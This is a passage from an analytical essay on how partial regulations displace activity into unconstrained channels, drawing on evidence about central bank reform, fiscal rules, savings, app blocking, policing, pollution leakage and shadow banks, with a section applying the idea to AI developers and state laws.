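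Across all 52 countries, inflation fell slightly after reform, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 40 reformers, inflation clearly declined in the middle group, with essentially no decline in the weak and strong groups. Acemoglu and colleagues translate the middle group's decline into 24 percentage points of annual inflation, starting from the sample's average of 58 per cent, which a few hyperinflations pull up. Starting from the median of 8 per cent, they get 11 points, which would mean falling prices, so neither figure describes a typical country very well. In an analysis that allowed for delayed effects, the long-run decline was about twice as large.

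The two economists who commented on the paper when it was published had different opinions of it. Alberto Alesina reran the analysis and found that dropping Argentina alone made the main results for the full sample statistically insignificant. He also objected to the grouping of countries, because more than a third have the top score of 7 and only a handful are in the weak group. When he moved some countries from the middle group to the weak one, the pattern disappeared, and the weak group now showed the decline.

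David Romer examined the charts for individual countries and, in 34 of the 40 that reformed, saw no clear fall in inflation beyond what its earlier path suggested. The six exceptions were Argentina, Mongolia, Nicaragua, Peru, Turkey and Uruguay. All were in the middle group, which he thought very unlikely to happen by chance. But he criticised the averaging of constraints over three decades. Turkey and Uruguay, for instance, had reached the top score a decade before their reforms, so they arguably belong among the strongly constrained countries. Romer thought it would be more robust to predict simply that, for a given level of initial inflation, a legal reform should work better the more strongly the political system constrains its leaders.

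These criticisms seriously weaken the claim about intermediate constraints. The evidence for it comes mostly from six countries whose classification is doubtful. Reform also usually came alongside other policy changes. Argentina, for example, had pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not as effects of independence.

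### The seesaw effect

Acemoglu and colleagues then asked what politicians did with the instruments they still had. When politicians lose one policy instrument and use another for the same end, they call this the seesaw effect. In their model, a lobby wants favours, and a politician can provide them in two ways that both hurt citizens. These can stand for inflation and wasteful public spending. The lobby pays the politician just enough to offset his concern about the harm to citizens. Before the reform, the lobby buys only inflation, because it is worth more to the lobby and hurts citizens less. The reform imposes a personal penalty on the politician for using inflation. If the penalty is large enough, the lobby buys spending instead.

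Such a switch backfires if d × h is above 1. In an example with invented numbers, the lobby values its first unit of inflation at 1 and its first unit of spending at 0.9, and it values further units of each steadily less. A unit of inflation harms citizens by 1 and a unit of spending harms them by 1.5, so h is 1.5. The same reform then has opposite effects in two countries that differ only in how much weight the politician gives to citizens.

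| Weight on citizens | Inflation before reform | Spending after reform | d | d × h | Harm to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.24 | Rises from 0.89 to 1.10 |
| 25 per cent | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.60 |

Inflation drops to zero in both countries. In the first, the politician cares so little about citizens that the lobby can buy spending, the more harmful favour, almost as cheaply as inflation, and the reform leaves citizens worse off. In the second, the greater harm from spending makes it expensive for the lobby to buy, so less of it replaces the inflation. Acemoglu and colleagues write that a complete switch like this leaves citizens worse off, but the second country meets their conditions for a switch and its citizens gain slightly.

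Colombia is the clearest real case that Acemoglu and colleagues give. In the early 1970s, President Misael Pastrana took office after an election that many people believed had been rigged. He sought support partly through cheap credit from the central bank, and inflation accelerated. The bank became independent in 1991. President Ernesto Samper faced a similar crisis in the mid-1990s, after the discovery that his campaign had taken money from the Cali drug cartel. In an earlier draft of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues report that he gave large pay rises to public employees, particularly teachers, whose union was politically powerful. The central bank tightened monetary policy while the government was loosening fiscal policy. But Pastrana had also raised public spending, even though he controlled the bank, so some of Samper's extra spending would probably have happened even if the bank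 had not been independent.

In the wider sample, government spending rose after reform in the middle group, the same countries where inflation fell. By one estimate, it rose by about 1 per cent of GDP immediately and 5 per cent in the long run. The other two groups showed no comparable rise in the main analysis. The result is fragile because the estimates from several other versions of the analysis could be due to chance, and because it relies on the grouping that Alesina criticised. Budget balances did not change significantly, perhaps because these governments also raised more revenue.

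Even a firm estimate of the increase in spending would not give the displacement rate, because inflation and spending have no common unit and the extra money may pay for schools or for patronage. Calling the whole increase displaced harm would require knowing what it bought and what politicians would have spent without the reform.

*Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) warns more broadly about reforms that treat a symptom, such as poor monetary policy, and leave its political causes in place. Such a reform can break up the coalition that keeps a government in power, and the government may react in damaging ways. The paper also advises looking at who gains power from a reform, because a policy that corrects an economic fault may give an already dominant group more influence over later policies, and the resulting losses may exceed the immediate benefit.

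### Allies in the governor's office

Politicians who can't set interest rates may still be able to choose the person who does. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, collected 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, and judged how independent each appointee seemed at the time. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Ties to the government.** They checked whether the appointee had come straight from a government post, shared the ruling party's ideology or had relatives in it. About 44 per cent had no such tie.
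- **Press coverage.** They read international newspapers for signs that the motive was political, and found none for 62.5 per cent of the appointments.
- **Expert opinion.** They contacted 587 academic economists, of whom 262 answered. These experts considered about 61 per cent of the governors independent when appointed.

An index from 0 to 1 combines the three. It seems to measure something real, because governors with higher scores were less likely to leave office early, and early departures are a common sign of political interference.

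Ioannidou and colleagues found no relationship between how strict a country's independence laws were and how independent its governors were, although the laws were meant to make governors more independent. This held both across countries and within the same country over time. Before a central bank could set policy by itself, stronger legal protection of the governor's appointment and tenure had no clear link with the kind of governor the government chose. Once the bank could set policy by itself, stronger protection was associated with distinctly more political appointments.

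Displacement would produce this pattern. A government that sets interest rates itself has little need of an ally at the bank, but it has more reason to appoint one once the governor decides alone and is hard to dismiss. Journalists and experts may also watch appointments more closely when the bank has more power, which could make appointments look more political. But the pattern also holds for biographical ties, which don't depend on anyone's impression. A bigger difficulty is that countries tended to pass several central bank reforms together, so Ioannidou and colleagues cannot attribute the change to any one of them.

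The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing under an IMF programme. This complicates the lesson from Zimbabwe, where outside pressure produced a law that did little. An outside body may get only a statute if that is all it seeks, but it may also limit the government's use of its other instruments if it keeps monitoring the government and can withhold membership or money.

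Countries whose governors scored one standard deviation higher for independence on the index also had lower inflation and a 4.1 percentage point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis, against an overall rate of about 5.5 per cent. Ioannidou and colleagues do not claim that political appointees caused the difference, since governments in financial trouble may be the most eager to appoint an ally. The difference in inflation largely disappeared where the central bank had an explicit inflation target, probably because a clear target leaves an ally less room to do favours.

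### The long-run record on inflation

Political appointments could have cancelled the benefits of central bank independence, but there is fairly good evidence that they did not do so completely. Early studies of rich countries found a strong link between legal independence and low inflation. Later work often failed to find the link in other countries, or showed that it depended on which other factors researchers included. Studies using longer and broader data have supported it more. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, in *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where central banks had more legal independence. The link was stronger in democracies but also held in other countries, which fits Romer's prediction better than the idea that reform works only where constraints on politicians are intermediate. Luis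 Jácome and Samuel Pienknagura (2022) followed 17 Latin American countries over about a century and found that inflation declined steadily after increases in independence.

Ioannidou and colleagues are more doubtful. They find that a central bank's legal independence no longer predicts inflation once they account for a country's other circumstances, but the governor's own independence does. Both findings can be true if the law helps on average but helps less when a government appoints an ally as governor.

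Inflation figures already reflect some displacement. If a government's ally at the central bank keeps interest rates too low, inflation rises, so a long-run decline in inflation is net of that effect. The figures do not capture extra public spending or anything else politicians did outside the bank. The reforms therefore probably did more good than harm on inflation itself, but their total effect on the public is harder to judge.

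### Deficit limits and creative accounting

Rules on government borrowing make displacement easier to measure, because what they limit and what escapes them are both sums of money. EU countries are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. A government's debt should grow by roughly the size of its deficit. When it grows by more, statisticians record the difference as a "stock-flow adjustment". The difference can have an innocent cause, such as a change in exchange rates that makes foreign debt more expensive. But a government can also support a struggling state company by buying its shares. The purchase counts as acquiring an asset, so it adds to the debt without adding to the deficit, even if the shares are nearly worthless.

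Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (2006) that the EU rules had led governments to replace reported deficits with stock-flow adjustments. The substitution was especially strong for the part of a deficit caused by a recession, when cutting spending or raising taxes hurts most. This agrees with a simple expectation about d, that more activity moves when the rule is harder to comply with.

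Here h is close to 1, since taxpayers owe each borrowed euro whichever account it came through. A deficit rule would therefore backfire only if hidden borrowing rose by more than reported borrowing fell. One could argue for a higher h, because voters and lenders can't easily react to debt they don't notice. In *It Isn't Just about Greece* (2014), James Alt, David Lassen and Joachim Wehner found that governments used such accounting tricks more where their budgets were less transparent.

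Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter combined 30 studies to examine the total effect of fiscal rules in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018). On average, fiscal rules went with tighter budgets, but the link was much weaker in studies that allowed for the possibility that thrifty governments are more likely to adopt rules.

Germany shows what can happen when a court blocks a way around a borrowing limit. Its constitution has limited new federal borrowing since a 2009 reform, with exceptions for emergencies. In 2022, legislators moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority from the pandemic into a climate fund, to spend in years when the limit would apply again. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023. In March 2025, parliament amended the constitution to exempt much defence spending from the limit and to allow a separate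 €500 billion fund for infrastructure. After the court had blocked the transfer, those who wanted to borrow more sought to change the limit itself, although Russia's war against Ukraine had also changed what many Germans thought their country should spend on defence.

### How far AI companies resemble these governments

An AI developer under a partial constraint is in a similar position to these politicians. It has a strong motive that the rule doesn't remove and several ways to act on it. It may also be able to influence the people who apply the rule. If developers can choose the auditors that Illinois will require, they will have something like a government's power to choose a central bank governor, and might use it in the same way.

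Romer's prediction is mildly encouraging for the US state laws. The developers they cover operate under working courts and cannot disregard a statute the way Mugabe could, so breaches of the bound channel should be less common. But those conditions do little about free channels, which a company can legally use.

A company also has less power over its rules than a government does. A parliament can amend its own constitution, as Germany's did, whereas a developer has to persuade someone else to change the law. If a developer finds a gap in the law, the legislature can close it without the developer's consent. This should make displacement easier to correct than in the countries Acemoglu and colleagues studied, provided the legislature notices it and the industry doesn't block the correction. Acemoglu and Robinson's concern about dominant groups applies to the second condition, because a rule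 that only the largest developers could afford to follow might increase their influence over the next rule. SB 53 largely avoids this by placing its heavier duties on the largest companies.

The record of these governments offers no guide to whether risk moves from one AI company to another. When a rule holds back one AI developer, a competitor may take its customers, but no rival government steps in to print money when a central bank stops.

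The largest difference is that outsiders can observe less about AI developers than about governments. Economists could study 52 countries over more than three decades because statistical offices publish inflation, spending and debt every year. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the laws on them are new. A deficit that a government hides still shows up in its debt. There is no comparable public figure for how heavily developers use their models internally, so risk could move to internal use long before outsiders could measure it.

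## Randomised experiments on partial limits

No one appears to have run a randomised experiment on AI developers. It would be hard to do because only a few companies train frontier models, and a law usually binds all of them on the same day, leaving no similar company for comparison. But researchers have run experiments in which people gave up access to one account or app, or a city sent extra police to some streets, and recorded what happened elsewhere.

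Randomised experiments measure the displacement rate, d, more directly than the record of central bank reforms, which often coincided with other changes. When a lottery decides who faces a limit, the two groups are otherwise alike on average. If activity in an unconstrained channel then rises more among those who face the limit, the limit caused the difference. Whether companies would react in the same way depends on why the people in the experiments did or didn't adjust.

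### Savings that customers lock away

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its main attraction was the restriction, a form of precommitment. The bank offered the account to 710 customers chosen by lottery, and 202 accepted.

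After a year, customers chosen for the offer had increased their total savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. The difference was about 80 per cent of their initial savings.

A customer could have locked money in the new account and run down an old one. Ashraf and colleagues checked for this and found that balances in customers' other accounts at the bank had also risen, by 221 pesos more than in the control group. That shows no sign of displacement within the bank, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 225 pesos to a rise of about 667. Only about 190 pesos per person had gone into the new accounts, so the result doesn't rule out that all of it came from the old ones. A better sign of new saving is that people in the offer group were 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their total balance at the bank by over a fifth,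 which they could not have done by moving money between accounts there.

The bank's records don't cover cash at home, accounts elsewhere or debts. Families in the area often pay for the yearly fiesta with loans from moneylenders, so a customer might have locked up some money and borrowed more. Ashraf and colleagues list as an open question whether customers moved money into the bank from savings they held elsewhere.

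The restriction was also easy to get around. A customer who had promised to reach a certain balance could borrow the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, unlock the account and pay the friend back. Ashraf and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone did this. These customers had asked for the restriction, so they had little reason to defeat it. But voluntary limits can fail in other ways. According to *When Commitment Fails*, a study of another Philippine savings product, people who only partly recognise their own lack of self-control tend to choose weak commitments and then default on them.

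### Danish savers who adjust and savers who don't

*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) uses tax records on the savings of the whole Danish population from 1995 to 2009, which cover most of what the Philippine bank could not see. The study compares people affected by sudden changes in tax rules or employers' pension contributions with otherwise similar people who were not affected, so it is not a randomised experiment.

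Denmark has two main kinds of tax-favoured retirement account, one that pays out a lump sum and one that pays an annuity. In 1999 the government made the lump-sum kind less attractive for people in the top tax bracket, by cutting the deduction from 59 to 45 øre per krone (a krone is 100 øre). It left the annuity kind alone. For every krone that people stopped putting into lump-sum accounts, 57 øre went into annuity accounts. Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 99 per cent of the other 43 øre went into ordinary taxable savings. Altogether, d was

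0.57 + 0.43 × 0.99 ≈ 0.996

The reform changed where people saved but had little effect on how much they saved. However, the data are also compatible with up to 28 øre of new saving for each krone the government spends on such subsidies.

The results were very different when saving rose automatically. Some employees moved to a firm that paid more of the same total compensation into their pension, leaving them with less take-home pay. They could have offset this by paying in less themselves, but most did nothing, and their total saving rose by about 80 øre for each extra krone from the employer. If the enforced saving is the constraint and the cut in other saving is the displacement, d was about 0.2. The estimate was similar for people who had lost their previous job in a mass layoff, so it doesn't seem to come from keen savers seeking out generous employers.

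Chetty and colleagues explain the gap by dividing people into active savers, who reconsider their plans when the rules change, and passive savers, who don't. Only 19 per cent of those who had been paying into lump-sum accounts reacted to the smaller deduction, and most of those who reacted stopped paying in completely. From the automatic contributions, Chetty and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 per cent of people are active savers, who tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated.

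The value of d can therefore also depend on the kind of rule. A less generous subsidy affects only people who react to it, and they are the ones who know where else to put their money. An automatic contribution affects everyone, including the majority who never undo it. A value of d from one kind of rule may be badly wrong for another, even in the same country and for the same kind of asset.

### Blocked apps

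Researchers can use mobile phones to record activity in many unrestricted channels at once. For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) recruited people with Android phones, mostly through universities, and installed parental-control software that recorded how long they used each app. After a week of normal use, he blocked Instagram for 124 participants and YouTube for 127, for one or two weeks. He blocked nothing for another 123. Participants did not know in advance which app they might lose. Many also installed software that tracked their web browsing on a computer, where he blocked nothing.

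The table gives the change in minutes per day relative to people who kept their apps. The phone figures also include data from a smaller, earlier experiment. The rows do not add up exactly, because Aridor estimated each one separately.

| Activity | Instagram blocked | YouTube blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The blocked app on the phone | −22.8 | −44.1 |
| Other social apps | +4.2 | +4.0 |
| Other entertainment apps | −0.6 | −2.6 |
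| Communication apps | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| All remaining apps | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| The same service on a computer | +1.6 | +9.2 |
| Total time on the phone | −16.3 | −51.4 |

Dividing the rows gives a separate d for each free channel. For Instagram, d was about 0.18 towards other social apps and 0.07 towards Instagram on a computer. For YouTube, the largest identifiable destination was YouTube on a computer, with a d of about 0.21. Aridor calls this minimal, which is reasonable for his purpose of finding out which apps compete with each other. But for someone who blocked YouTube because of its content, about a fifth of the blocked viewing would have moved to a computer, where it would be just as harmful per minute.

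By one of Aridor's estimates, people spent 82 per cent of the time they would have spent on Instagram, and 93 per cent of the time they would have spent on YouTube, off their phones. The margins of error are wide, from 26 to 94 per cent for Instagram and from 71 to 95 per cent for YouTube. People who lost access to YouTube also seem to have spent slightly less time on other apps, though that could be chance.

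An experiment with Facebook found a stronger effect of this kind. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,844 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election, then had a randomly chosen subset do it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* reports that those who deactivated used other social media less, and spent more time on offline activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In this case the other services were complements to Facebook rather than substitutes, so d between them was negative.

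It is unclear why people who lost Instagram used other social apps more, while people who gave up Facebook used them less. The Facebook users were away for longer and had agreed to a price for leaving. Aridor reports that Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and relied on their own estimates of how they had spent their time, which can be inaccurate. Any of these factors could have contributed to the different results. Whatever the reason, one can't assume that similar services are substitutes, or even infer the sign of d from their similarity.

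### Extra police on some streets

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether policing displaces crime, because a burglar who sees a patrol can walk to the next street. In 2016, Bogotá tested this at an unusually large scale. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes how the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, improved city services, both or neither. The researchers could then compare crime on these streets and on the streets around them.

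Crime fell modestly on the streets that got more attention, and in most cases it appears to have moved to neighbouring ones. In their 2019 working paper, Blattman and colleagues concluded that the two policies together could have reduced total crime by at most 2 or 3 per cent. But they found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5 per cent across the city, while property crime moved most easily. If that is right, a simple count of crimes understates the benefit, because the crimes that moved nearby did less harm than those prevented.

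Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. Someone who steals for a living still needs money when the police are on his usual street, but a man who might have stabbed someone in a fight usually doesn't look for another fight elsewhere.

Other evidence on crime is more encouraging. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Across 574 checks for changes in crime elsewhere, they found displacement in 26 per cent and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the target, in 27 per cent. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two, the crime displaced to other places was usually smaller than the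 reduction at the target.

These percentages count checks for displacement, so a large shift in crime has the same weight as a tiny one. Many of the evaluations had no random assignment and covered only a few places. Such studies can easily miss displacement that spreads thinly over many nearby streets. The Bogotá experiment is therefore stronger evidence about patrols in a dense city, but the review covers a much wider range of measures.

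### What makes the rate high or low

Displacement was nearly complete in the Danish tax reform, where savers could move money to another pension account that served much the same purpose. It was much lower for phones, where no other app offered quite the same thing. But the closest substitute isn't always in the same official category. People who lost YouTube, which Google's app store lists under entertainment, spent no more time on other entertainment apps. By a measure that gives less weight to the heaviest users, they spent about 15 per cent more time on social apps. When Aridor asked participants why they used each app, 37 per cent of Instagram's users and 92 per cent of TikTok's named entertainment. A regulator who watches only the channels a statute groups together could likewise miss the one people switch to.

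A close substitute makes little difference if nobody moves to it, as the passive Danish savers illustrate. In the Philippines, customers who had used their ordinary accounts in the six months before the study did not save more when the bank offered them a restricted account. The gains came from people who had not been using their accounts. In both countries, the people whose total savings hardly changed with a new product or subsidy were those who already managed their money.

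The length of a study can raise or lower d. People need time to find substitutes. Participants who lost YouTube spent 3.5 more minutes a day on newly installed apps than the control group did, and one said they had not known other apps had similar content. Aridor expects a longer shutdown to cause more substitution, because people would change their habits and move to other apps together with their friends. He treats his estimates as a lower bound for that case.

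The motive can also weaken over time. *Demand for Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that participants who lost Instagram for two weeks used it less even after they got it back. Facebook use also stayed lower after the four-week deactivation. In Denmark, the extra saving from automatic contributions did not shrink over ten years, so passive savers didn't slowly become active ones.

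### Which kind of saver a company resembles

None of these experiments tested companies, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference. A large developer probably resembles the active savers more than the passive ones. Active savers in Denmark had more wealth and financial knowledge than others, and a frontier developer has a lot of both. It also has more to gain from responding to a rule. A Dane who kept putting 10,000 kroner a year into a lump-sum account after 1999 gave up 1,400 kroner (about $215) a year in tax relief. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a rule that costs 1 per cent of revenue costs $5 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of legal advice.

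High stakes alone may not lead people to offset a change, since most Danish employees didn't do so even when their employer's pension contributions changed by 5 per cent of their pay. But an AI developer employs lawyers and policy staff to notice new rules and work out what they still allow. Like the thief in Bogotá, it also has a sustained motive, because investors expect revenue whichever channel it comes through.

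The comparison may not hold. Large organisations have habits too, and a developer may keep an old procedure because changing it would disrupt many other things. Even a developer that actively looks for a substitute for public release may not find a good one if internal use earns less. The small firms, schools and hospitals that use AI models are probably more like passive savers, so a default setting built into a product might change their behaviour with little displacement.

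The number of actors also matters. The Danish d of about 0.2 for automatic contributions is an average over a majority who did nothing and a minority who offset the change. A rule on frontier models binds only a few companies, so there may be no passive majority to keep the average low. If two or three of the largest developers adjust actively, d for the whole industry could be close to theirs.

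## Natural experiments on partly regulated firms

Factories and banks have to earn a profit, so they resemble AI developers more closely than savers or phone users do. Regulated firms aren't chosen at random, but many laws cover some plants, lenders or places and leave similar ones alone. Economists treat such a law as a natural experiment and compare how the two groups changed after it took effect. If emissions fell by 30 per cent at covered plants and by 10 per cent at the others, they attribute a fall of about 20 percentage points to the law.

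The comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the law, and if the law had no effect on the uncovered group. Displacement breaks the second condition. Suppose each group makes 100 units. The law reduces output at covered plants to 88, and uncovered plants grow to 108 by taking some of the lost business. The gap between the groups is 20, but total output has fallen by only 4. To measure displacement, researchers have to compare uncovered plants that have a particular reason to expand, such as those with the same owner as a covered plant, with other uncovered plants.

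### Air pollution that moved to water and to other counties

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on certain pollutants in the air. If even one monitor in a county exceeds a limit, the EPA can declare the county in "non-attainment", and the state must then impose stricter permits on plants there. Plants in other counties face lighter rules. A firm in a non-attainment county could respond by releasing its waste into water or land, or by producing more at a plant elsewhere.

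Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, tested both possibilities with the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory. Large plants must report to it each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. Most figures are engineers' estimates rather than measurements, but plants have less reason to understate them because the penalties are for false reports, not high emissions.

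*Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016), the working paper behind the article, covers 1992 to 2014 and concentrates on particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust. Air emissions fell mainly at plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded pollution above the limit, so Gibson counted only those plants as regulated. They cut their air emissions by 38 per cent and increased their water emissions by 105 per cent. Wet scrubbers, which are common, could produce this result because they clean exhaust gas by spraying it with water and chemicals, which leaves a dirty liquid. Gibson cites a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and then emptied the liquid into the Allegheny River.

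Water emissions rose by 105 per cent, but from a low base, since the plants in the inventory released about six times as much into the air as into water. If a plant started with 6 pounds of air emissions and 1 pound of water emissions, the first would fall by 2.3 pounds and the second would rise by 1.05. The rise would offset about 46 per cent of the fall, so d is about 0.46. This figure is rough because the 105 per cent applies only to plants that release something into water, and many don't.

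At that d, the shift to water would cancel the gain only if a pound in the water did about 2.2 times as much harm as a pound in the air. Gibson says the harm from water pollution is hard to quantify because there are few good studies. He also notes that the priority list under federal water law contained 126 chemicals, while the inventory contained 689, so plants may have been able to release many of the inventory's chemicals into rivers with little oversight.

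He then looked at plants in counties that met the air standards. When one plant became regulated, air emissions at its owner's unregulated plants in the same broad industry rose by about 13 per cent. Even a small percentage increase can add up because the average regulated firm had many such plants.

| | Regulated plants | Same firm's unregulated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Number per firm | 1.4 | 21 |
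| Air emissions per plant beforehand | 8,970 pounds | 717 pounds |
| Change per plant | −38 per cent | +13 per cent for each regulated plant |
| Total change | −4,772 pounds | +2,740 pounds |

By this calculation, leakage offset 57 per cent of the reduction, so d is 0.57. The published article's abstract gives 11 per cent instead of 13 and drops the 57 per cent figure. With 11 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the offset would be about 49 per cent. An earlier draft, *Dirty and perverse* (Gibson, 2014), estimated 17 per cent and concluded that total emissions rose. Even 17 per cent would offset only about three-quarters of the reduction in the 2016 calculation, so other inputs must have changed too. All three versions found leakage, but they differ on whether it was large enough for a backfire.

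A check in the working paper supports the idea that regulation caused the shift. A plant's emissions did not rise if its sister plant was in a non-attainment county but more than eight kilometres from an offending monitor, where regulators seem to have done little. However, when Gibson grouped plants by narrower industries, the leakage estimate was similar but could have been due to chance.

The leaked air pollution probably did less harm per pound, because it went to counties with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people. If harm is proportional to population, h is about a third, and with d at 0.57, d × h for this channel is 0.19. When the water channel is included, total harm would have risen only if a pound of pollution in water did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a pound in the air.

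### Why an earlier study found no shift to water

Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, had asked the same question about water and land and reached the opposite answer. He studied the iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997 and found that plants in counties that fell into non-attainment reduced their releases into the air and into all other media by roughly equal amounts. That would make d negative.

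The two studies differ in which plants they count as regulated. Greenstone counted every plant in a non-attainment county. If regulators concentrate on plants near the monitor that recorded the violation, his average combines a few plants that changed a lot with many that barely changed. The studies also measure change differently. Suppose a plant cuts its emissions from 100 to 60 over two years and keeps them there for eight more. Comparing emission levels before and after the cut gives a drop of 40, while averaging the yearly changes over all ten years gives a decline of 4 a year. Najjar and Cherniwchan (2017), in *Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing*, draw the same distinction, describing Greenstone's result as about growth in emissions and Gibson's as about their level.

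When Gibson applied the older approach to his own data, he found only small reductions in air emissions and no clear rise in emissions to other media, so the difference in method seems to explain much of the disagreement. He also left out the years before 1992, because changes in reporting rules made recorded pollution jump sixfold between 1990 and 1991, in the middle of Greenstone's period.

Gibson's approach is better suited to finding displacement, but it has weaknesses. He chose the one-kilometre cut-off by looking at where the fall in air emissions faded out in the same data, so his estimate of that fall may be too large. In primary metals, which includes iron and steel, water emissions more than tripled while air emissions fell by only 4 per cent. That fall seems too small to explain so much new water pollution. Each industry had few regulated plants, so this result may be noise.

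### Firms with somewhere else to produce

Other studies of the Clean Air Act also found that firms moved production between their plants, but their estimates of how much differ. *Intrafirm Leakage* (2020) examined the ozone rules and found that extra emissions at firms' unregulated plants, together with plant relocation, fully offset the reductions at regulated plants. This implies that d is about 1. The effect was strongest among highly productive firms and in industries whose goods are easy to ship.

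In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) used confidential census data to follow plants from 1963 to 1987. By 1987, regulated plants had lost 26 per cent of their employment relative to other plants. Regulated plants that belonged to firms with several plants were 15 percentage points more likely to have closed, while those that were their owner's only plant were no more likely to close than before. Owners seem to have closed regulated plants mainly when they could produce elsewhere.

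In Curtis and colleagues' model of these results, 60 per cent of the relative decline in employment was a real fall in regulated areas and 40 per cent was growth elsewhere, the same proportions as in the opening example, where 12 units disappeared and 8 reappeared. The 40 per cent is a share of the relative decline, not the displacement rate d, which would be about 0.67 if the two areas had been equally large. Even after this leakage, the model implies that regulation reduced deaths from pollution by 1.7 per cent, or about 10,500 a year.

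China's "Top 1,000" programme provides a displacement rate that is easier to interpret. From 2006 the government set energy quotas for 1,008 of the largest industrial energy users. It chose them by their 2004 consumption, so no firm could shrink in time to avoid the list. In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ownership records to find companies in the same groups that had no quota. Regulated firms reduced their energy use by about 16 per cent and their output by about 20 per cent. Output at related firms in the same narrow line of business rose by about 12 per cent. Because these firms were smaller, the increase replaced 40 per cent of the lost output, so d was 0.4 within the group.

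Unrelated competitors also grew. A simple comparison of regulated and unregulated firms suggests savings equivalent to roughly 100 million tonnes of coal a year. After allowing for both kinds of leakage, Chen and colleagues put the figure at 48 million tonnes, or 4 per cent of total energy use. h was close to 1 because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a firm emits it, the related firms became no more or less efficient, and production did not shift noticeably towards more polluted or populated areas.

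The programme's designers had expected firms to save energy by becoming more efficient. Firms cut output instead, probably because improving efficiency would have required expensive machinery that takes years to install. This left customers for other firms to serve. Najjar and Cherniwchan found something similar in Canada, where air standards covered two pollutants with very different clean-up costs. For nitrogen oxides, which are fairly cheap to control, the average plant reduced emissions by 33 per cent with little change in output. For fine particles, which need costly equipment, the average plant reduced emissions by 15 per cent and output by 11 per cent. When firms can comply cheaply at their existing plants, there is less production for others to take over.

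Displacement between related companies isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues cite research that found no spillover from French firms in the European Union's emissions trading scheme to unregulated firms. The regulated firms had not cut production much, so there was little for others to take over.

### Lenders that are not banks

A shadow bank makes loans without taking deposits, which exempts it from many banking rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, report that shadow banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. During that time, regulators made lending more expensive for ordinary banks, partly by requiring them to fund more of it with their shareholders' money. But online lenders also improved their technology, so the growth alone doesn't show that regulation moved lending to shadow banks.

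To separate the effects of regulation and technology, Buchak and colleagues compared places where new regulatory burdens affected banks to different degrees. They looked at capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, mortgage lawsuits, and the transfer of some banks to a different supervisor. Banks shrank more where these burdens were heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, they attributed roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to technology. Their estimates in an earlier version of the paper (2017) were about 55 and 35 per cent.

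The 60 per cent is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation caused, whereas d is that regulation-caused growth divided by the fall in bank lending that regulation caused. Suppose regulation accounts for 60 of every 100 loans that shadow banks gained. If it also reduced bank lending by 80 loans, d is 0.75, and if it reduced bank lending by 200, d is 0.3. Shadow banks filled only part of the gap, so d was below 1, but the published shares aren't enough to work out how far below.

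Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks gained more market share among less creditworthy borrowers. Loans to these borrowers are more likely to go unpaid, which suggests an h above 1. However, if a shadow bank fails, the government has no insured depositors to repay. The purpose of the rules also matters, because capital requirements aim mainly to make banks safer, and a bank with more capital is safer even if some of its customers go elsewhere.

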